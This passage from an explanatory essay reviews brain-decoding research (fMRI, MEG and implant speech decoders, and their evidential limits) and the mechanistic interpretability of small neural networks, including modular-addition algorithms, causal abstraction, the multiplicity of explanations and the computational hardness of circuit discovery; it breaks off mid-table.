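Decoding the words people hear or read is harder. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained a decoder on recordings from 723 people who heard or read a total of five million words. Decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better for reading than for listening, and more data always improved it. The system in Yang and Duan's *MEG2text* (2026) had the correct word among its ten best guesses 64% of the time, about 17 percentage points more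 than an earlier system. Part of the gain came from a better rule for turning the same signal features into words. A poor score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the recording, because a better decoder might extract it.

### Describing videos from brain activity

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) decoded short videos instead of speech. Six Japanese volunteers watched the videos in an fMRI scanner, and other people wrote 20 English captions for each one. A language model converted the captions into features, and Horikawa trained a linear regression to predict these features from brain activity.

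For a new video, Horikawa searched for a description whose features matched those decoded from the brain. The search began with a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a second language model replaced some words and inserted others, and the program kept the candidates whose features were closest to the decoded ones. After 100 rounds, the fragments had become sentences. Horikawa then compared each description with the captions of 100 videos. The description matched the correct video's caption about half the time, while chance would be 1%. When the volunteers only remembered a video, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best of them.

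The sentences also had a sensible structure, and Horikawa tested whether this came from the brain or from the language models. Without an order, the words "bird", "eats" and "snake" could describe either animal eating the other. When he shuffled the words of a finished description, it matched the brain-decoded features less well, which suggests that those features carried some information about word order. When he trained decoders on captions with shuffled words, the search produced jumbled text, so the search doesn't turn everything into good English.

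These controls don't show whether the decoder can tell a common event from a rare one with the same parts. The videos came from the web and mostly showed ordinary scenes. A decoder that detected a man, a dog and biting could guess that the dog was biting the man, and would usually be right. Horikawa acknowledges this and calls for tests with unusual scenes. He describes the method as an interpretation of brain activity, not a literal reconstruction of what is in someone's mind.

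The memory test had another possible flaw. The volunteers read a written cue telling them which video to recall, and because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, the decoder might have picked up traces of the reading. Horikawa ran the decoder on brain activity recorded while they read the cue. It did worse than during recall and was close to chance for most volunteers, so the cue is unlikely to explain the result.

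### Reconstructed pictures that may be partly invented

Other researchers try to reproduce the picture a person is looking at. Brain-IT, a system from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, predicts two sets of features from fMRI recordings. One describes what is in the picture, and the other its rough layout, colours and outlines. An image generator then produces a picture that fits both. The developers used recordings of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over a year. With an hour of recordings from a new person, the system matches earlier methods that used about 40 hours, according to Business Today's *This AI system can turn brain activity into images*.

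Brain-IT still makes mistakes. The Brighter Side of News' *New AI can reconstruct what you’re looking at by reading brain activity* describes a dog in a bathtub that was reconstructed as a goat of a similar colour, and a cake that was reconstructed as three sandwiches. These errors look as convincing as the successes because the image generator fills in realistic fur and bread whether or not the brain signal supports them.

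Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, argued that some earlier systems had benefited from an easy test. These systems used the same photographs as Brain-IT, which fall into a limited number of clusters, and the test pictures resemble the training pictures. The systems did worse on a collection whose test categories didn't occur in training. The researchers suspected that many impressive reconstructions came from recognising a familiar category and then inventing an example of it.

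A little algebra explains why unfamiliar pictures are hard. A linear decoder's prediction for a new recording r is a weighted sum of the features of its n training pictures, y₁ to yₙ:

ŷ = a₁(r)y₁ + a₂(r)y₂ + … + aₙ(r)yₙ.

The decoder's output is a weighted sum of the training pictures' features, and the recording affects only the weights a₁ to aₙ. Suppose one feature measures "animal" and another measures "grass", and the two are equal in every training picture. They will then be equal in every weighted sum too. If the person looks at a cat on a carpet, the decoder must either add grass or leave out the cat, even if the brain activity perfectly distinguishes animals from grass. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, more varied training pictures reduced it.

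Brain-IT's training set also included brain activity that a second model predicted for photographs nobody had viewed in the scanner. This helps the system learn about more kinds of picture, but the predicted activity contains only what the second model has already learned about the brain. The separate layout features are a better answer to the criticism that the system merely classifies pictures, since knowing that a picture contains a banana doesn't reveal where the banana is. To answer it fully, the developers would need to test on categories absent from training, as Shirakawa and colleagues did.

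### Implants for speech

Implanted electrodes give far better results. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes work with a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Most people could no longer understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles for speaking.

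As the man tried to speak, a program predicted every 80 milliseconds which phoneme, or unit of speech sound, he was attempting. Language models then assembled the phonemes into words and sentences. On the first day, after half an hour of training, the system got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. The team excluded his first attempt from the results because he cried with joy when his words appeared. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of training, the system got 90.2% right with a 125,000-word vocabulary. It later reached 97.5% and was still that accurate after more than eight months.

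A language model couldn't achieve this without the brain signals, because it has no way to determine what the participant is about to say. But in ordinary conversation, the researchers didn't know what he meant to say either. They established the intended words for 78% of a sample of 1,189 sentences by asking him, considering the context, and examining the phoneme predictions. Using the phoneme predictions is slightly circular, since they come from the system being tested. In one session, the researchers checked all 43 sentences with him, and 2.5% of the words were wrong. He used the system for over 248 hours, including for work.

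*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) lists this among the field's main advances. Another participant's implant produced 78 words per minute, compared with about 32 for this man, but a quarter of them were wrong.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether similar implants could decode words that people only imagine saying. In four participants, imagined words produced patterns like those of attempted words, but weaker. Three participants imagined whole sentences, and the system got between 14% and 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested with two participants, it got between 26% and 54% wrong. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting to speak, which is tiring.

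The participants in these tests were imagining words on request. To find out whether the implants could also pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for, Kunz and colleagues had two participants count coloured shapes on a screen, expecting them to count silently in words. A normal language model might have turned noise into "one, two, three", so the researchers used one that contained only numbers and treated each independently. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during the count, but they didn't when the researchers ran the same analysis on imagined sentences about other things.

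The researchers also tested open-ended thoughts by asking participants to think about, for example, a favourite quotation from a film. The system produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish this output because they couldn't be sure it reflected what the participants were thinking.

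| Decoder | Recording | What the person provides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2023 | fMRI | about 16 hours of listening | about a quarter of decoded words occur in the story |
| Tang and Huth, transfer | fMRI | 70 minutes of watching silent films | over half the score of a decoder trained on the same person |
| Horikawa | fMRI | watching and recalling videos | right video out of 100 about half the time |
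| Brain-IT, 2026 | fMRI | one hour of viewing pictures | similar pictures, with some wrong objects |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, 2026 | MEG | ten hours of typing | 39% of words wrong |
| Card and colleagues | implant | about two hours of attempted speech at first, more later | 2.5% of words wrong |
| Kunz and colleagues | implant | up to an hour of inner speech, plus earlier attempted speech | 26% to 54% of words wrong |

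All of these systems need the person's help. In earlier work, Tang found that his decoder needs cooperation for both training and use, and the version that transfers between people still needs a willing person to watch the films. But Tang and Huth warn that people might agree to watch a film without realising that the recording could later help someone decode language. For people with implants, who have already had surgery and trained the system, the risk is that it decodes something private by accident. Kunz and colleagues showed two ways to prevent this. A decoder for attempted speech can learn to ignore inner speech, and a decoder for inner speech can stay off until the user imagines a keyword.

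### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that successful decoding is not strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents. Many neuroscientists assume that it is, an assumption they call the decoder's dictum. A decoder can use any difference between two patterns, but the rest of the brain may be unable to detect that difference, or may not use it. Similarly, a few transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip tracked the brightness of the screen without controlling it.

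In one of Kunz's participants with a speech implant, a decoder used signals from an area that controls movement to identify which of seven words he was hearing. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 80% when he tried to say the words aloud. This probably doesn't mean that the area matters more for hearing words than for saying them. The area may need information about heard words, or that information may just reach it from other areas without being used, and we can't tell which from the decoder's accuracy.

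Some neuroscientists reply that they use linear decoders, which only add up weighted signals. A neuron does something similar with its inputs, so other parts of the brain could in principle read the same information. But a decoder sums signals from voxels all over the brain, with weights chosen by a computer, and there may be no neuron that receives all those signals. Linear decoding therefore shows only that the information is in a form the brain could use.

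Comparing decoding with behaviour can help show whether the brain uses the decoded information. In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher asked people to identify the category of briefly shown objects. In early visual areas, the category could be decoded even when people got it wrong. In a later area involved in recognising objects, the patterns were much more informative when people answered correctly, which suggests that the brain relies on this area for the task. Similarly, when a participant had to remember a sequence of arrows, Kunz and colleagues found the arrows easier to decode if she remembered them as words rather than images. However, paying more attention might improve both the signal and the answer without either causing the other.

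To rule that out, researchers have to change the signal. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome did this with monkeys trained to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in one visual area each respond most to a particular direction, and neighbouring neurons usually prefer similar directions. When the researchers passed a weak current through a group that preferred upward motion, for example, the monkeys reported upward motion more often, which showed that the brain used these neurons' activity to produce the report.

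None of the decoders in the table has passed such a test. The recordings support readout of the words people hear, the videos they watch or recall, the keys they press, and the words they try or imagine saying. For reconstructed pictures, the evidence is firmer for the general subject than for the details. The decoders that did equally well on noise or zeros didn't achieve even readout. The case for more than readout is strongest for Card's system, since other evidence shows that the area it records from drives the muscles used in speech. But the implant only records, so it can't show that the particular patterns it detects are the ones that move the tongue. The test isn't currently possible with fMRI, because nobody can set thousands of voxels to a chosen pattern.

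None of these decoders recovers an algorithm either, and a successful decoder can be misleading about how the brain represents information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers stored numbers in binary and successfully decoded them using features based on their decimal digits. This worked because each binary number corresponds to exactly one decimal number. Tang's and Horikawa's success with features from language models therefore doesn't show that brains encode meaning as language models do.

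Decoding across different kinds of input has a similar weakness. A decoder trained on pictures may also work on text even if the brain doesn't use one abstract code for both. Reviewers of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* pointed out that people may picture a scene as they read about it, or silently describe a picture as they look at it. Tang and Huth's volunteers may likewise have been narrating the silent films to themselves.

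## Small neural networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers have far more control over an artificial neural network than over a brain. They can read every activation exactly, change any of them, and rerun the network as often as they like. But they still don't know what algorithm the network uses, because nobody wrote it. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, until its outputs are right, and the resulting network may use steps that nobody expected. Some researchers therefore study networks small enough to analyse completely, trained on tasks as simple as adding two numbers. Others build networks that implement an algorithm they chose, so they know the algorithm in advance.

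### Adding numbers on a circle

Five hours after 10 o'clock, a 12-hour clock shows 3 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which the count goes back to 0 when it reaches 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The network has a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each possible input. An attention layer combines information from the two inputs' embeddings, and a layer of 512 artificial neurons processes the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

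The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned a general method.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights and activations. The network in effect places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The embedding contains the coordinates of this point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention layer and the neurons then combine the two inputs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

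cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

When c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible.

For example, take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. The number 3 sits at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97). The first two identities turn these into the point (0.62, 0.78), which is where 1 sits on the circle. The scores are:

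| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 − c | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| cos(2π(3 + 5 − c)/7) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The answer 1 scores highest, and it is correct because 8 is one more than 7.

With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the output. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

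Several kinds of evidence support this account. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present in the embeddings, and the later layers made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. A formula with five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each pair of inputs and possible answer.

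Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the scores. When they removed any one of the five frequencies, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70%, so the rest of the signal was contributing nothing useful. They also measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies during training, and found that it was building the general method long before its results on unseen pairs improved. This is strong evidence that they recovered the algorithm, though it took a great deal of manual work on one tiny network.

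### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and argued that similar networks often use a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with a normal attention layer and others with one that always gave both inputs equal weight. The Clock needs to multiply values from the two inputs, which a normal attention layer can help with. The networks with equal weighting seemed to use a different algorithm.

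Zhong and colleagues called the alternative the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle. It takes the midpoint of the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is on the line from the centre to 3, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 5. In general, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

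The Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which gets smaller as the inputs get further apart on the circle. For four sums that equal 1 modulo 7, the right answer gets these scores when k = 1:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Marr expected different algorithms to fail in different ways, and the Clock and Pizza algorithms do. In a network without normal attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed on pairs of numbers at particular distances from each other. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

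When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the attention layer, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed circles. About two-thirds of the single-layer transformers they trained had embeddings that didn't meet their standard for a circle, including some that formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

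*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are not different algorithms but versions of one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, a few remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 7. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way. One group favours answers roughly four apart, and combining the groups leaves a single answer.

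In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the total input to each group of neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both networks, this input formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza algorithm does. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If so, Nanda's team was right about the circles and the final scores but wrong about how the network combines the two inputs.

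Zhong's networks did differ in their outputs, so the dispute is partly about how much outputs must differ for two algorithms to count as distinct. But researchers also still disagree about what the neurons do, even though they have complete recordings of a network that only adds.

An algorithm can also look unreadable because the analyst describes it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found that the networks used every frequency, and suggested that multiplication was less interpretable than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the use of a mathematical tool designed for addition. With a tool designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network seems to turn multiplication into the addition of exponents, which it can do on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is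 3^(2 + 3) = 3⁵, which is 5.

### Swapping internal states

These disputes raise the question of what it means for a network to use an algorithm. Many researchers answer with causal abstraction, which requires that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for the field, to prevent "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's inner workings.

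Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think it first calculates S = x + y and then adds z. We believe that a certain group of neurons carries S. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 5, 2 and 6. Then we repeat the first run, but set those neurons to the activations they had in the second. In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 7 while z is still 3, so the output should be 10. Other hypotheses predict other outputs:

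| What the swapped neurons carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| y + z | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| the whole sum | 13 |

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy. If h(u) is the activation of the chosen neurons on input u, and S(u) is the variable's value, a perfect score means that

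network(u, with h set to h(v)) = algorithm(u, with S set to S(v))

for every pair of inputs u and v. A full test does the same for each variable, and for several at once.

The variable may not have neurons of its own. For example, S might be half the sum of two neurons' activations. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore devised distributed alignment search, which translates a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, swaps some of these, and translates the result back. Training adjusts the translation to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. In the original version of the method, the translation is linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the activations.

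### Networks built to contain a known algorithm

To check whether such methods give the right answer, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "axbx", the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4. The program marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr puts the marking in a layer of neurons and the averaging in an attention layer, so researchers know where each step happens.

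Compiled networks are unusual in that each variable has its own place and most weights are zero. A method that works on them may fail on a trained network, where many variables can share the same neurons. Lindner's team tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training some of them to fit into less space. A compressed sorting network still sorted correctly, but its intermediate activations no longer matched the original's, so the researchers could no longer be sure it was following their program.

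The networks in InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, instead learn by ordinary training with swaps added. After each swap, the training program adjusts the weights to move the output closer to what the chosen algorithm would give. It also penalises the network if parts outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the circuit is still known.

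Gupta's team used these networks to test automated methods for finding circuits. One of the most accurate was ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and restores those that matter to the output. Its designers had already reported that it could recover the circuits of two small Tracr programs exactly with suitable settings. Faster methods that only estimate the effect of each removal generally did worse, though one was nearly as accurate. These results are encouraging, but finding which connections belong to a circuit is easier to score than explaining what the circuit does. The benchmarks also contain only algorithms that researchers thought to include.

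### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even a method that finds the intended algorithm may find others that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this by listing every candidate for some very small networks. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One takes A OR B and then rules out the case where both inputs are 1. Another checks separately for A without B and for B without A. They agree on every output but have different intermediate steps:

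| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then listed all the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. For example, if a neuron's activation equals the number of inputs that are 1, we can read it as either OR or AND, as with Shagrir's circuit with three voltage ranges.

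They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that passed the swapping test perfectly. They tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms on their list and found 159 such matches, including some for both. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers increased from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

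Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the 45,702 explanations contain far fewer than 45,702 distinct algorithms. XOR is also easy to explain in many ways, because an explanation has to be right for only four combinations of inputs. A harder task might rule out more candidates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to logic gates, but those layers were as narrow as the ones in the XOR network. Nobody could list every explanation of a large network in this way, and even finding a single minimal circuit can be computationally hard.

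### Matching any algorithm to any network

In these tests, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allowed the translation between network and algorithm to be arbitrarily complex. They proved that, under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task then passes the swapping test perfectly on any network that performs the task.

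The proof makes five assumptions. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as we can with all finite texts. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activations that would produce it. The network needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. It must also perform the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for most networks, though they note exceptions.

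Roughly, the theorem holds because the translation can compute the algorithm itself. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so a complex enough translation can identify the input from the pattern and calculate the value of each variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it can calculate what the algorithm would output and choose a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce that output. The result is close to Putnam's theorem about rocks, but it also covers inputs and swaps, which Putnam's labels did not.

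A theorem of this kind doesn't show that anyone could find such a translation in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, the network receives two pairs of items and has to answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The natural algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. With linear translations, this algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which would normally suggest where in the network the comparisons take place. With non-linear translations, which were themselves small neural networks, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex translation scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. However, an algorithm that just stores the first of the four items scored only about 50% with every type of translation. Sutter and colleagues think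 their non-linear translations were too small to make it fit.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Of the four model sizes they discuss, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a non-linear translation, the algorithm passed every swap on models of all sizes when their weights were still random. These untrained models don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that the network performs the task. The translation must have supplied the ability, just as the person who labels the rock's states supplies its chess moves.

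### Choosing between explanations

One response is to restrict the translation, for example to weighted sums. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear translations failed early in training and improved roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, so it can't settle how they store it, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have been learning part of the task too.

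There is a similar debate about probes. Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case in which engineers train a language model to write captions from the activations of an image-recognition network. The language model is technically a probe, but nobody would credit the image network with the language model's ability to write grammatically. They also report a proposal to give a probe the same type of structure as the network it examines, so that it picks up information in a form the network could use. A similar limit on translations would allow some non-linear ones but rule out the most powerful.

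Others prefer the simplest explanation that works. In the Pythia experiments, simple non-linear translations reached perfect scores only after some training, while the most complex one succeeded at almost every stage. A researcher could therefore ask how complex a translation has to be, and whether a trained network needs a simpler one than a random network does. Sutter and colleagues accept a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy but know of no principled way to balance the two. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux's networks, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it involved one more neuron.

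Having several explanations may also be acceptable. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which look very different but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that reliably allows this may be good enough. Having several is less satisfying if the aim is to find out which steps the network goes through. Two explanations of the XOR network might also make the same predictions for every test so far but different predictions for a new intervention, in which case at most one of them is right.

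Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring more of each explanation, such as a reason why the parts it leaves out don't matter. Nanda's team did something like this when they removed the other frequencies and the network improved. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for judging explanations on five dimensions and notes that the field's standards are still changing.

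The most practical check is to test an explanation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did badly. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, so the translation had evidently memorised the training names. But the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs. In the other experiments, complex translations still worked on unseen examples because those were of the same kind as the training examples.

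## Searching a trained network for the circuit behind a behaviour

Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate circuit because their network had only six hidden neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Any subset of these 144 heads could be the circuit behind a given behaviour, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, candidates. A computer that tested a billion per second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Researchers who want more detail search among the model's roughly 32,000 connections between components, which have about 10⁹⁶³³ subsets.

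A search can be fast even when the number of candidates is huge. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of a road map. The number of possible routes between two towns can grow exponentially with the size of the map, but a navigation program finds the shortest one in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of junctions. Complexity theorists have proved that many versions of circuit search have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

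### Explaining one decision

Explaining a network's output in terms of its inputs alone is easier than finding the circuit that produced it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of program that make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, from a list of yes-or-no features. A decision diagram, a more general form of decision tree, checks one feature at a time, and each result determines what it checks next. A single-layer network adds up the weights of the features that are present and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network feeds the results of many such sums into further layers.

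| Question | Decision diagram | Single layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features would have to change to reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
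| If we know some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is quick to check. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because checking a proposed solution means ruling out a vast number of counterexamples. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder still.

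Extra layers make the first question harder to answer. Suppose a single-layer network gives four features the weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, and approves a loan if the total is at least 6. An applicant with all four features scores 11. Losing the first feature leaves 6, which is still enough, but losing the second as well leaves 3. Reversing the decision therefore takes two changes, which a program can find by removing the features with the largest weights first. This method fails in a multilayer network because a feature can count for one applicant and against another, depending on their other features.

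By this measure, multilayer networks are harder to explain than decision diagrams on all four questions, and harder than single-layer networks on three. Barceló and colleagues also found that some questions get harder as networks get deeper. They don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. A single-layer network with ten thousand weights is easy for a computer to query, but nobody could keep all the weights in mind.

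### Finding a small circuit is NP-hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about the neurons inside multilayer networks, which are also part of every standard transformer. Their main example is the sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that still gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are removed. Given a network M and an input x, the task is to find a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x).

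The proof that this is NP-hard turns a known NP-hard problem, the clique problem, into a circuit search. The clique problem is to decide, given a list of people and their friendships, whether there is a group of k people who are all friends with each other.

The corresponding network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and one output neuron. The input neuron switches on all the person neurons. A friendship neuron switches on only if it receives signals from both friends' neurons. The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are on, because that is how many friendships a group of k mutual friends has.

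Suppose k is 3 and the circuit may have at most eight neurons. The input and output take up two, and the output needs three friendship neurons, which leaves three neurons for people. Three people can have three friendships only if they are all friends with each other. A circuit within the limit therefore exists exactly when three people form a clique, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly. The same argument works for any k, with a limit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons.

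This network has only four layers, and all its non-zero weights are 1, so making networks shallow or their weights small doesn't remove the difficulty. Looking only for small circuits doesn't remove it either. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10³³ possible circuits of ten neurons. Some NP-hard problems can be solved by methods whose running time grows exponentially only with the size of the thing sought, and a method that took 2¹⁰ × 10,000 steps here would finish almost at once. Adolfi and colleagues showed that no such method exists for circuit search, assuming a standard conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP. Trying every subset of neurons works if the whole network is tiny.

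Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help much either. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest possible size. For necessary circuits, which are sets of neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit, no such method can even guarantee a size within any fixed multiple of the smallest.

### One input or every input

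A circuit that works on one input may fail on the next. We can check a circuit on a single input by running it and comparing the outputs. To be sure that it always works, we need

C(x) = M(x) for every possible input x.

Checking that a circuit matches the network on every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes about 10³⁰ comparisons, unless the network has structure that allows a shortcut. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit that works on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches the network on a test set but not on other data.

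*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between reproducing a program's decisions on test data and reproducing them on all possible inputs. The program it analysed recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations of block values. Simas proved that checking whether even one input variable can be removed without changing a program's decisions is coNP-complete in general. This program was a decision tree, however, whose branches group combinations that share a decision, so Simas could check the groups instead of every combination.

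Adolfi and colleagues classified many other questions about networks:

| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
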